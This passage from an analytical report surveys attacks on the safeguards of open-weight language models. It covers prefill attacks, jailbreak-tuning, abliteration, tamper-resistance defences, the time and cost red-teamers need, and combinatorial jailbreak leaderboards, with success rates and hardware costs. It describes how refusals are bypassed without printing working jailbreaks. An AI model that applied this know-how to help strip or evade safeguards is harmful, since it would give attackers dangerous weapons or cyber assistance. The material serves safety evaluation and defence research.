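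| Qwen3-Next Instruct | Over 90% | Close to 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b, reasoning skipped | 92% | At least 99% |
| GLM-4.7 | 74% | Close to 100% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | About 32% | 75% |

How much prefill contributes to these rates depends on how often a model complies without it. DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful response to 83% of the requests within 115 tries without a prefill, so prefill could add at most 17 points to its any-strategy rate. On this model, prefill mainly reduced the number of tries needed, since five with the best strategy were enough for over 90% of the requests. Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3-Next models refused far more reliably without a prefill, so nearly all of the success on them is due to the attack.

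The baseline also gives some protection against false alarms, which add up quickly over 115 responses. If the judges often mistook refusals for help, the plain tries would have produced high rates on every model. The judges could still make more mistakes on prefilled responses, which sound more compliant. The researchers read some of the responses and found that the judges had made a few errors in both directions.

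Success depends heavily on the choice of prefill strategy. Averaged over the six models in the table, the most effective strategy succeeded on 73.7% of requests, while the simplest, a generic opening that doesn't refer to the request, succeeded on 19.6%. Some strategies worked on one model but almost never on another. A model's refusal after one simple prefill is therefore weak evidence that it would resist others.

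Larger models were no safer against prefill attacks. Within the Llama 3, Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss families, the any-strategy rate was mostly similar across sizes, and it rose with size in one series of Qwen3 reasoning models. Struppek and colleagues infer that vulnerability to prefill depends more on training data and safety training than on parameter count.

### Reasoning helps until the attacker skips it

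In most of the reasoning models, the researchers placed the prefill at the start of the reasoning. When this worked, the harmful material appeared almost entirely in the reasoning, and the model often then refused in its final answer. They counted these cases as successes because the reasoning usually contained organised instructions or working code.

When the prefill was placed in the larger gpt-oss model's reasoning, all 115 tries together succeeded on only 25% of the requests, because the model mostly used the reasoning to explain why it shouldn't help and then refused. When the researchers skipped the reasoning and prefilled the final answer, the rate rose to at least 99%. The requests, the judges and the number of tries were the same, so this is some of the clearest evidence that reasoning can protect a model, but also that it offers little protection when the attacker can skip it.

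Skipping the reasoning makes the model worse at mathematics. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, gpt-oss-120b normally scores 96.2%. With the reasoning skipped, almost every prefill strategy lowered that score by between 10 and 54 points. The researchers then wrote a prefill specifically for gpt-oss, without much effort to optimise it, that left the reasoning in place. It succeeded on 92.2% of the harmful requests and lowered the MATH-500 score by only 4.8 points. Its harmful responses were also longer, averaging 2,912 tokens compared with 1,754 for the general strategies.

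Qwen3-Next Thinking, the most robust model in the study, was also more vulnerable to a tailored attack, which raised the best single-strategy success rate from about 32% to 54.8%, and to 83.8% when the researchers also cut the reasoning short. Part of the model's apparent robustness was therefore due to the other attacks not being designed for it. Prefilling lowered the two Qwen3-Next models' MATH-500 scores little or not at all, except with strategies that garbled the text, which rarely worked as attacks.

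The study also compared prefill with copies of three models that had already been altered to remove refusals. With five tries per request and without prefill, the altered copy of gpt-oss-120b gave harmful responses to 98.3% of requests, the copy of Qwen3-Next Instruct to 91.6%, and the copy of Qwen3-Next Thinking to 78.2%. Prefill reached similar rates when all the strategies were available, but it needed up to 115 tries per request.

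When GPT-5.2 compared pairs of successful responses for clarity, completeness and depth, the method it rated higher depended on the model family. For gpt-oss, it rated the prefilled response higher in 86.9% of pairs. For the two Qwen3-Next models, it rated the altered copy's response higher in 85.8% and 92.2% of pairs. This was a preliminary comparison with a single judge, and nobody checked whether the more detailed responses were correct.

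The requests were mostly general questions that need little reasoning, and the researchers didn't test specialised technical ones. This probably makes the attack look more useful than it would be to someone with a difficult problem, especially on gpt-oss with its reasoning skipped. The test does show that refusals in these models give very little protection against anyone who can write the start of the output.

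### Early tests of fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1 and other models

Prefilling doesn't change the model's weights, so the attacker has to repeat it for every request. An attacker who fine-tunes the model has to remove the refusals only once, and the model then answers ordinary prompts. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) reported one of the first such tests on DeepSeek's reasoning models, two weeks after R1's release. It used jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to comply with requests that use a particular jailbreak.

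The researchers fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, rather than R1 itself. They tested the full 671-billion-parameter R1 only against jailbreak prompts, where it seemed somewhat less robust than the other models. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro through the companies' own fine-tuning services. Before fine-tuning, all four models refused almost everything and scored at most 6% on StrongREJECT. Afterwards, all four scored above 80%.

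Murphy and colleagues' highest-scoring version of the DeepSeek model reached over 93% and refused only 1.7% of the requests. When they read its responses, they found that it had stopped reasoning and that its answers were much worse, so they highlighted a lower-scoring version rather than choosing by success rate alone.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, published by FAR.AI in July 2025, deals with this problem by combining willingness with knowledge:

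effective dangerous capability = share of dangerous requests answered × accuracy on technical questions

The safety gap is the increase in a model's compliance rate multiplied by its accuracy on technical questions when someone removes its safeguards. Suppose removal raises compliance from 10% to 90% in two models, one that gets 30% of the technical questions right and another that gets 70%. The gap is 24 points for the first and 56 for the second, although their refusals were equally easy to remove. In the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, across sizes from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, the measured gap increased with model size.

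The product is a rough measure. The technical questions are multiple-choice with four options, so a model that knows nothing still gets about 25% of them right. They are also harmless, and a model's accuracy on dangerous requests may differ. But the product explains why the same removal matters more in a large model than in a small one.

### Twenty-one models and nine kinds of tampering

These early tests used few attacks, and the outcome of fine-tuning depends heavily on settings such as the learning rate. A safeguard can look strong just because the tester chose bad settings. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) therefore ran an automated search of 40 trials for each combination of model and attack, a total of 7,560 trials across 21 models and nine attacks.

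Two of the nine attacks fine-tune the model on harmless data to test whether ordinary customisation unintentionally weakens the safeguards. Three fine-tune it on harmful data, and three are versions of jailbreak-tuning. The ninth disturbs the model's internal activity while it runs, without changing the weights.

For each combination, the team reports the most harmful version that kept most of its capability. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and set the limit at

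(accuracy before − accuracy after) ÷ accuracy before ≤ 0.10

so a model that started at 45% could fall to 40.5%. Without this limit, the search would have favoured broken models. Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro when the team looked only for the highest harmfulness score.

The limit is imprecise. The team used 560 questions, so a score of 45% has a 95% interval of about four points either way, which is almost the whole loss that the rule permits. Asking the same questions before and after tampering reduces the noise, but choosing the most harmful of 40 versions will tend to let through some whose loss the test underestimated by chance.

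All 21 models failed against at least one tampering attack, each with a highest average StrongREJECT score above 0.74. For models of 7 to 8 billion parameters without special defences, the highest average was between 0.86 and 0.90. These averages do not measure the share of requests answered. One version of jailbreak-tuning was the most damaging attack on 14 models, with plain fine-tuning on harmful data close behind. Even fine-tuning on harmless data left Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an average score of 0.35.

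A high final score can largely reflect how harmful the model was before tampering. Mistral-7B-Instruct ended at 0.90, among the highest scores in the test, but it started at 0.64. Post-training, the stage in which developers usually add refusals, had no consistent effect on final scores. Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 after malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for the version without post-training, while in the Llama 3 family the post-trained models usually ended up more harmful. The team attributes the Llama result to better answers, since both versions refused about equally often.

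The University of Waterloo's press release about this study, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, describes the 21 models as leading and among the most popular. That description is generous, because the models all come from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and have at most 8 billion parameters. The list contains no DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM or gpt-oss model. The team also ran a smaller check on two larger models, using one kind of harmful fine-tuning. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8-billion version, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83. The weakness therefore extends beyond small models, but the study provides no direct evidence on models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

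### Training meant to survive tampering

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make safeguards last. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveys fifteen and sorts them into two strategies. Most are meant to keep the model from learning harmful behaviour. TAR, for example, simulates an attack during training and rewards the model if it still refuses afterwards. The others, such as SEAM, are meant to make a successful attack useless by arranging the weights so that learning to help with harm damages the model's general ability.

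Developers of methods for making models resist harmful fine-tuning often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps or examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the best results in independent tests are only around several hundred steps. Methods that hold up longer tend to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency.

TAR did best in *TamperBench*, though not by enough to matter. Its published version lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's worst score after tampering by 0.12. But the defended model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 45% for the original. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. The 10% limit is measured from the defended model's score, so this earlier damage doesn't count against the attacker, who still ends up with a much worse model. A second method,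 CRL, gave some protection against accidental damage from harmless fine-tuning but almost none against deliberate attacks.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to each of three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. Some did better against a weaker attack limited to 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. This attack raised Qwen3-8B's score to 0.56 without a defence, but to only 0.07 after the team tuned a defence called Booster against it. Those limits could be realistic for a company's fine-tuning service, but not for a downloaded copy of the model.

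Zloczower and colleagues tested six defences against an attacker who keeps fine-tuning. They applied each defence to four models and fine-tuned each defended model at three learning rates, making three passes through 9,000 harmful examples. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, and its StrongREJECT score rose by 0.372 on average. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defended models' final scores were within 0.013 of the undefended model's.

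Their explanation is that each method protects against a limited attack, such as a small change to the weights or a short simulated attack, while a real attacker chooses his budget after seeing the released model. This seems right, but even a tiny increase in harmfulness would count as "more harmful than at release". One defence kept harmfulness low throughout on one of the four models, and in several other runs harmfulness rose only as the model lost capability, so an attacker would have gained little from those runs.

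An attacker may not need more fine-tuning. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested TAR and SEAM against abliteration, which removes refusals by editing the weights without training. The table shows success rates on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for three sets of harmful requests.

| Model | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
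| No defence, no attack | 13% | 5% | 7% |
| No defence, edited | 85% | 97% | 97% |
| SEAM, no attack | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| SEAM, edited | 73% | 96% | 93% |
| TAR, no attack | 5% | 4% | 29% |
| TAR, edited | 26% | 62% | 33% |

SEAM's protection almost disappears, while TAR's partly survives. The rates count a request as a success if any of 96 edits worked, so they overstate how often a single edit would succeed. A single edit, chosen in advance using separate requests, still succeeded against SEAM on 58% and 84% of requests in the first two sets, but on only 8% in HarmBench, where reaching 90% took five edits. TAR's HarmBench result is also uncertain, because the paper gives both 33% and 77% for what it describes as the same full search.

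Kuo and colleagues also tried prefill, which added less than ten points in most of the tests on this model. Their results look very different from FAR.AI's, possibly because they used one fixed, generic opening, the kind that also did badly in FAR.AI's study. Their remedy, which includes abliteration in the safety training, lowered the success rates by 10–20%.

If developers have begun to use effective defences, newer models should be harder to edit. The developer of a recent editing method has claimed that older techniques increasingly fail on new releases. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, tested this claim on five pairs of older and newer models from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families, with the same search budget for each. After editing with the older techniques, the newer models' refusal rates ranged from 1 point below to 37 points above those of their predecessors.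 With the recent method, they ranged from 26 points below to 34 points above.

Only some of the newer models are harder to edit, and even that result depends on the test. The increase for the two Gemma models came entirely from requests for malicious code and was reversed on the public sets of harmful requests. Young used the recent method only once per model and stopped each search after 100 trials, limits that a determined attacker has no reason to keep. None of the models had more than 32 billion parameters.

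Developers can also try to limit what a model knows, in addition to training it to refuse. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which removed dangerous knowledge from the training data, reports resistance to a larger amount of harmful fine-tuning than earlier work had tested.

Few developers test for these attacks before release. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, with published results from harmful fine-tuning done before release.

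### What each level of access demands

Attacks that need more access aren't always harder to carry out. Someone who attacks through prompts alone needs no hardware, but may need skill and patience to find a prompt that works on a new model. With prefill, the attacker has to send requests through a program instead of a chat window, but then a general strategy often works at once. FAR.AI produced its general prefills automatically. Only the more robust models needed a tailored prefill, and FAR.AI has since timed how long people take to find one for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

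Prefill doesn't require a local copy of the model either, because several hosts let customers write the start of an answer through their APIs. FAR.AI capped harmful responses at 4,096 tokens, so 115 tries at one request produce at most about 471,000 tokens. If a host charges $3 per million tokens, that output would cost at most about $1.40.

To tamper with a model, an attacker needs its weights and somewhere to run them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites a project that undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. More recently, Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They think finding suitable training data might be a bigger obstacle than computing, but they consider this an open question. Abliteration costs even less. According to Young, it needs a few hundred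 example prompts and a single graphics processor, and automated tools are publicly available.

These estimates come from models of modest size. Forkast reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. The official weights store most of them in about 4 bits each, so the file takes up roughly 1.4 terabytes. An H200, one of the two data-centre processors that NVIDIA lists as supported hardware for the earlier Kimi K2.5, has 141 gigabytes of memory. Ten H200s would hold K3's weights with almost no memory to spare, so in practice an attacker would rent two servers with eight each. At an assumed $3.50 an hour per processor, the two servers would cost $56 an hour. A home computer could not run K3, but an individual could afford to rent the servers for a few hours, which may be enough.

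Fine-tuning a model of this size is harder than running it, because training needs extra memory and software that can spread the work over many machines. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* handles models of up to about 300 billion parameters on a server with eight H100s, and it can't fine-tune models stored at reduced precision or spread over several servers. Each of these three limits rules out a model like K3. A skilled team could write its own software, but the public tests of tampering provide little evidence of how much effort that takes. FAR.AI ran its prefill attacks on DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, so the evidence on the largest models is much better for prefill attacks than for changes to the weights.

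| Attack | Knowledge | Hardware | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt in a chat app | None to copy a prompt, more to find one | Any device | Little or nothing |
| Prefill through a host | Basic programming | Any computer | About a dollar per request |
| Prefill on one's own copy | Setting up a model | From a good laptop to two large servers | Nothing extra, up to about $56 an hour |
| Running a model that someone else altered | Setting up a model | The same | The same |
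| Altering a model of up to 70 billion parameters | Using public tools, or some machine learning | One or a few graphics processors | Tens of dollars, up to about $200 |
| Altering a model of over a trillion parameters | Engineering across many machines | Several large servers | No public measurement |

The last two rows apply only to the first person to alter the weights, because everyone else can use the altered copy once it is published. A tamper-resistant safeguard therefore has to stop the most capable person willing to publish an altered copy.

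Every user of an open-weight model has to pay to run it, which makes third-party hosts important for the largest models. A host such as Together, which Agarwal used to test Kimi K3 without Moonshot's filter, spreads server costs over many customers and charges each only for the tokens they use. It can also refuse prefilled answers, add filters and close accounts, so users who can't afford their own servers again face some of the outer safeguards. Those who rent whole servers avoid the prefill restrictions and filters, but the host can still close their accounts. Hosts therefore provide the most protection for trillion-parameter models and almost none for a model like gpt-oss-20b, which runs on a laptop.

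## How long skilled red-teamers need

Time is the main resource an attacker spends when using only prompts. FAR.AI has published how long its red-teamers took to get past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and UK AISI has published times for several unnamed models.

### Three ways past DeepSeek-V4-Pro

In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test*, dated 11 May 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and terrorism. The testers then used three attacks, all through DeepSeek's official API.

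| Attack | What the attacker controls | Time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak, copied unchanged | User prompt | About 15 minutes | 100% |
| False claim of authority | User prompt and system message | About 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Prefill | User prompt, system message and start of the answer | About 150 minutes | 99.6% |

Every attack scored at least 98% in every domain. FAR.AI doesn't state how many requests it used, how many tries it allowed for each, or who judged the responses. If 99.6% is a simple share of requests, FAR.AI used at least 223, because one failure among fewer would round to a lower figure. With 223 requests and no harmful answers, the true rate for direct requests could be at most about 1.6%, so sampling error matters little. The judge could matter more, since a lenient one might pass vague answers. But FAR.AI also reports that the jailbroken model kept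 nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, which makes empty answers less likely.

The attacks with more access took longer because they had to be newly developed, while the 15-minute attack used a jailbreak that somebody else had written for DeepSeek-V3.2 and shared on social media. An attacker would have no reason to spend 150 minutes on the third attack after the first had worked on every request, but FAR.AI wanted to find out how many different routes exist. Blocking the public jailbreak would have left the other two.

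The testers went through DeepSeek's own service, so the attacks got past any filters that DeepSeek runs there as well as the model's refusals.

### Why the same model looked resistant in the MLCommons benchmark

FAR.AI broke DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 15 minutes, even though the model gave unsafe responses less often under the MLCommons attacks than when asked directly.

Averaging over the 11 attacks can explain most of the conflict. If one attack worked on every request and the other ten on none, the average success rate would be 9.1%, below the eight models' average of 11.08% for direct requests. A model could therefore look safer under attack than when asked directly, even if one attack always worked.

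The public jailbreak also had an advantage because its author wrote it for the previous DeepSeek model. MLCommons needed attacks that it could run on models from many developers, so its secret set might not have included one that fits DeepSeek's training unusually well.

The requests also differ. Models answer some of MLCommons' requests without any attack, so an attack can lower the rate. Models answered none of FAR.AI's requests without an attack, so an attack could only raise the rate or leave it unchanged.

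Differences in access explain less, because the public jailbreak needed access only to the user prompt yet had the highest success rate of FAR.AI's three attacks.

FAR.AI doesn't say whether it tried other attacks that failed, so its 100% isn't the chance that a random prompt from the internet will work on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The MLCommons result suggests that this chance is low. To test whether averaging hid the weakness in MLCommons' result, someone could run the public jailbreak on its 264 requests with the same judge. A rate near 100% would show that it did, while a much lower one would point to the requests or the judges. Either way, FAR.AI's result is better evidence of whether the safeguards can stop a determined attacker.

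### UK AISI's attack times

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, is based on two years of testing. The institute's red-teamers have found a universal jailbreak for every system they have tested. They say the forbidden information these jailbreaks extract is about as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would give. Davies, who works on this testing, gave further times in his talk.

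| What differs | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Recent models from two developers, biological misuse | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Two kinds of request to one model | About 10 minutes for other harms | About 5 hours for biological misuse |

UK AISI attributes the progress to added layers of safeguards, such as OpenAI's deliberative alignment, a form of safety training, and Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which monitor conversations as they happen. Companies have aimed much of this work at biological misuse, which is why the same model can take five hours to jailbreak in one domain and ten minutes in another. UK AISI adds that a domain with few legitimate uses may be easier to defend, because blocking it disrupts ordinary users less. Even in a defended domain, the testers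 got some malicious requests answered without any jailbreak.

We can't assume these long times apply to downloaded models, because software on the company's servers may have slowed the testers down. UK AISI found that open-weight models can be jailbroken much faster than well-defended closed models, and about as fast as closed models from less careful developers or in less defended domains. FAR.AI needed 45 minutes for a new attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. That is consistent with UK AISI's finding because it is close to the 30 minutes for the weaker of the two developers, though the two teams used different requests and standards.

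FAR.AI, which hosts a recording of the talk, writes in its summary that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems. Davies didn't give that number in the talk, and said only that there had been much less progress where attackers can change the weights. A single ratio also isn't very informative when closed models differ this much. Being 15 times easier would mean taking 20 minutes if the closed model takes five hours, but two minutes if it takes 30.

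### What a reported time leaves out

Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric" and says his team is working on better ones. One problem is that the time depends on what the testers already know. In the comparison of two models six months apart, testers spent 10 minutes finding and applying a public attack on the first model, and seven hours developing a new attack on the second. The UK AI Security Institute describes the difference as about 40 times more expert effort, but the two times measure different tasks. There was still real progress, because the testers would presumably have used a public attack on the second model too if one had worked. But the size of the ratio depends heavily on which attacks were public when the first test began.

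FAR.AI's figure of 150 minutes also excludes the testers' earlier research. Two of the three people who tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro had published the study of 50 models by Struppek and colleagues three months earlier, so they already knew which kinds of prefill tend to work. A programmer who had never heard of prefill would start without that knowledge.

Testers also get better with practice. Davies says that whenever defenders made progress, his team came up with more sophisticated attacks. If the team improved in the six months between the two models, seven hours of its work would have accomplished more at the end than at the beginning, and the ratio of 40 would understate how much harder the second model was to attack. Public attacks create an error in the opposite direction, and nobody has measured either error.

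The measured time also depends on when the tester stops. A tester who stops at the first harmful answer will finish long before one who wants a single attack that works on nearly everything. UK AISI times the search for a universal attack with a high rate of compliance. FAR.AI's attacks reached 99.6% or more, but it doesn't say what threshold it set or whether a rougher version was already getting, say, 80% after 20 minutes. The rougher version would be enough for many attackers. A curve of success rate against hours worked would solve this problem, as a curve against attempts does for a fixed attack.

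Some searches never succeed, and leaving them out makes a model look easier to break than it is. Suppose five testers get eight hours each. One finds a bypass after two hours, another after four, and three give up at the end. The average for the successful testers is three hours, though most of the team worked for eight and found nothing. If a tester has the same small chance of success in every minute, a better estimate of the average time needed is

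average time = total hours worked by all testers ÷ number of successes

which gives (2 + 4 + 3 × 8) ÷ 2, or 15 hours. When nobody succeeds, the result is only a lower limit. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), also from FAR.AI, reports such a limit in money for two closed models, for which the testers found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000.

Luck makes single searches unreliable as well. Under the same assumption, the chance of having found a bypass by time t is

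1 − e^(−t/m)

where m is the average time needed. If two models had the same m, the second search would still take at least 42 times as long as the first in one case out of 43, or 2.3%. Luck alone is thus an unlikely explanation for 10 minutes on one model and seven hours on another. But if each time comes from one search, as UK AISI's wording suggests, it reveals little about the size of the difference. A 95% interval for the ratio of the two averages would run from about 1.1 to about 1,600. Real searches are probably less random than this, because testers learn from their failures and because applying a known attack is hardly a search at all. Several testers working separately on each model would still be worth far more than one.

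For these reasons, the published times are best read as rough classes, and a difference between 30 and 45 minutes is not meaningful. Minutes usually mean that a known attack worked. An hour or two means that an expert had to write a new attack but the safeguards were fairly easy to bypass, and most of a working day means that they were hard to bypass.

### Finding a bypass and reusing one

Writing a new jailbreak takes some understanding of how models respond and the patience to revise an attack many times. Anyone who can copy text can use an existing jailbreak that needs only the user prompt. FAR.AI's 15-minute figure measures the ability to use an existing jailbreak. The person who wrote the jailbreak for DeepSeek-V3.2 may have needed an hour or a month, but the people who copied it didn't have to repeat that work.

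A jailbreak saves later users little effort unless it works on more than one request. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* reports that FAR.AI raised the model's compliance from 0.3% to as much as 99.4% with a short prefill. FAR.AI used the same text for chemical, biological and cyber attacks, so once the testers had it, the next request took no further thought.

Unless FAR.AI's testers had early access to the model, they found the bypass, measured it and wrote it up within 16 days of the launch. Moonshot launched the model on 24 October 2026 and released the weights on 5 November, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. FAR.AI published its result on 9 November, four days after the weights came out.

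Reusing this bypass requires access more than skill. The attacker has to control the start of the model's answer, which for a model this large means renting servers or finding a host that accepts prefilled answers. The public jailbreak for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is easier to reuse because it requires only an account with DeepSeek's API.

A long attack time protects a model less if other people can keep reusing the attack once someone finds it. Suppose an expert needs seven hours to jailbreak a model, then posts the attack and 1,000 people use it. The search averages out to 25 seconds per user. If the company can block the attack on its own servers, the next expert has to start again, and seven hours of work after each fix can add up to serious protection. With a downloaded model, the seven hours delay the first publication by less than a day, and after that each user needs only the 15 minutes it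 takes to find and paste the text.

An attack can also keep working when a new model is released, as the V3.2 jailbreak shows. Someone who had collected jailbreaks for one generation could start by trying them on the next.

But copying works only if a suitable jailbreak is already public. CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks on GLM-5.2, and even the best tended to make its answers less detailed. Someone who can copy attacks but not write them would have got nearly everything from DeepSeek-V4-Pro but probably little from GLM-5.2, at least through prompts. The skill needed therefore depends partly on what other people have published, and it can drop as soon as someone publishes a jailbreak that works.

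### Mindgard's jailbreak of two Kimi models

Many reports of jailbreaks give neither a rate nor a time. In 2026 Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, said it had jailbroken Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm in July. Mint, relaying a BBC story, reports that the models would then discuss biological weapons and assassinations and suggest further ideas unprompted. Mindgard did not establish whether any of the information would work.

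It also said a jailbroken K2.6 could let hackers run code on computing resources connected to the model and reach the internet from there. This harm would differ from a dangerous answer because the attacker would be using someone else's machines. The claim suggests that at least part of the testing was done on a hosted service, where Moonshot could change the surrounding software.

Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii au convins un IA chinez să le explice cum se fabrică* reports that Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July, wrote again about a week later, and published a blog post on 12 September that left out the essential details of its method. According to Mindgard, Moonshot got in touch only after the BBC had asked Moonshot for comment. Moonshot told the BBC that it was reviewing the matter internally and discussing it with Mindgard. In an email asking Mindgard for more information, Moonshot said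 that its model had generally shown a high refusal rate for such requests in internal evaluations.

Moonshot's statement and Mindgard's finding can both be true. A model can refuse nearly every direct request and still comply when given one well-made attack, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did in FAR.AI's test a few months later. Moonshot doesn't say whether its evaluations included attacks. If they didn't, a high refusal rate is little evidence that the model resists jailbreaks.

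If Mindgard's account is accurate, the case shows that a bypass existed for the two models. Mindgard sells this kind of testing and has withheld the evidence others would need to check its account. The case doesn't show how many requests the jailbreak worked on or how long it took to find. Știrile ProTV says jailbreaks in general are complex and can take a lot of time and persistence, which is true of finding one but not of copying it.

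### The label "low-skill attacker"

FAR.AI writes that "low-skill attackers" were able to bypass DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards, but its account of the test includes no low-skill attackers. The first of the three testers is a research scientist whose FAR.AI profile, *Lukas Struppek*, lists a doctorate on generative AI with an emphasis on security, privacy and safety. FAR.AI also does this work professionally. Its *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* describes its work with OpenAI to test GPT-5 and improve the model's safeguards.

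The label is an inference from how simple the finished attacks are. FAR.AI says they need no complex implementation or advanced knowledge of machine learning. This is convincing for the public jailbreak, which was already on social media, needed no changes, and worked on every request. A novice might take longer than 15 minutes to find it and set up an API account, but it's hard to see what would stop him.

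For the other two attacks, the label fits only someone who already has the text. FAR.AI describes them in general terms without printing them, so a novice would have to write their own. In 45 minutes, an expert makes many small decisions, such as which approach to try, how to read a partial refusal and when to abandon an idea, and experience helps with all of them. The finished attack may be a few simple lines, but we can't judge from that how many people could have written it.

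The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is more careful, describing its seven hours as expert effort and expecting a novice to need far longer to develop a similar attack. That expectation is also a judgement, because neither UK AISI nor FAR.AI has published times for novices.

Only about a quarter of the red-teamers in Gray Swan's public competition broke any model, which is indirect evidence that jailbreaking skill varies widely. They had volunteered for a jailbreaking contest, so they were probably more interested and more able than the general public. But the models included well-defended closed ones, some participants may have given up after a few tries, and the published totals don't show how long anyone worked. The totals do suggest that we can't estimate a novice's time by multiplying an expert's by a constant, because many novices may never succeed.

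Justifying the label would require timing people who have never done this before. One group would have to develop a bypass from scratch, and another could search the internet for one. Both would get the same downloaded model, requests and time limit, and the researchers would report failures as well as successes. The group that could search would probably have done nearly as well as FAR.AI on DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026. It is much less clear how the group starting from scratch would have done, and that result matters most for a newly released model, before anyone has posted an attack that works on it.

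## Attacker skill measured by cost, and automated attackers

An attacker can replace some skill and time with paid computing. FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, launched in July 2026, is the fullest public attempt to work out what a jailbreak costs in dollars. The first edition tested only closed models, and FAR.AI doesn't appear to have added an open-weight one since. The leaderboard's prices therefore don't apply to DeepSeek or Kimi, though most of its method could.

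### 1,500 attacks from 67 techniques

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) started with 67 jailbreak techniques. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request and can work alone, 21 strengthen an attack without containing the request, 17 disguise the text, and 6 are fixed follow-up messages. Most came from papers, code repositories and online forums. The team adapted these rather than copying them because it expected companies to have blocked the exact public versions. The 67 techniques can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways.

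The team ran 1,500 attack combinations on each model. A program drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. Both pools were spread about evenly over the 23 request-carrying techniques, so the red-teamer's experience affected only what they added to each technique. All the attacks were static, because running adaptive attacks on so many requests would have cost too much, though adaptive attacks can do better against the most robust models.

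Timm and colleagues used 360 requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical requests that are harmful whatever reason the user gives, and two outside experts rated each of these. The other half were openly malicious. They used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write most of the requests, and three other open-weight models to rate drafts of the technical ones, because closed models often refused.

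Running every attack on every request would have been too expensive, so each attack had to pass three stages, separately for each model and domain.

| Stage | Requests per domain | Share that must succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 others | 50% |
| 3 | All 72 | 75% |

An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it passed the third stage in at least one domain. An attack that works on 75% of requests has only a 3% chance of failing the first stage, while one that works on 25% has an 11% chance of passing it.

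GPT-5.4-mini scored each response from 0 to 1 on compliance, relevance to the request, and the share of expected harmful details it contained. A success needed at least 0.75 on each of the first two and at least 0.5 on the third. This judge rarely counts a failed attack as a success, but it misses 23.6% of true successes. An attack that worked every time would therefore score about 76% on average, barely above the threshold for a universal jailbreak, so the counts of universal jailbreaks are probably too low.

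### Random search against one expert

| Model | Random, of 1,000 | Expert, of 500 | Random rate | Expert rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 6.3% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 1.8% | 46.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Timm and colleagues describe the expert's advantage as roughly an order of magnitude. In raw counts, the advantage was a factor of 6 for Grok and 13 for Gemini. But the random pool was twice as large, so per attack tried, the expert did 12 times better on Grok and 26 times better on Gemini.

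One person built the whole pool of expert attacks, so the results don't show how much experts vary. A different red-teamer might have reached 40% on Grok, or 90%. The 500 attacks also resemble each other because the red-teamer kept adding techniques that had worked before, so the 385 successes represent far fewer than 385 separate weaknesses.

The expert mostly exploited weaknesses random search had already found. Across the ten combinations of domain and vulnerable model, the average success rates of the expert's and the program's pools had a rank correlation of 0.93. The expert's advantage came largely from knowing which techniques to include and leave out. The five techniques the expert favoured most, relative to the program, all raised the success rate, while five the expert never used had little effect or lowered it.

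A program could learn much of this from the random search results, which show how much each technique helps. It could then draw the useful techniques more often, which would probably narrow the gap, though the study didn't test this.

### How the price rises from $58

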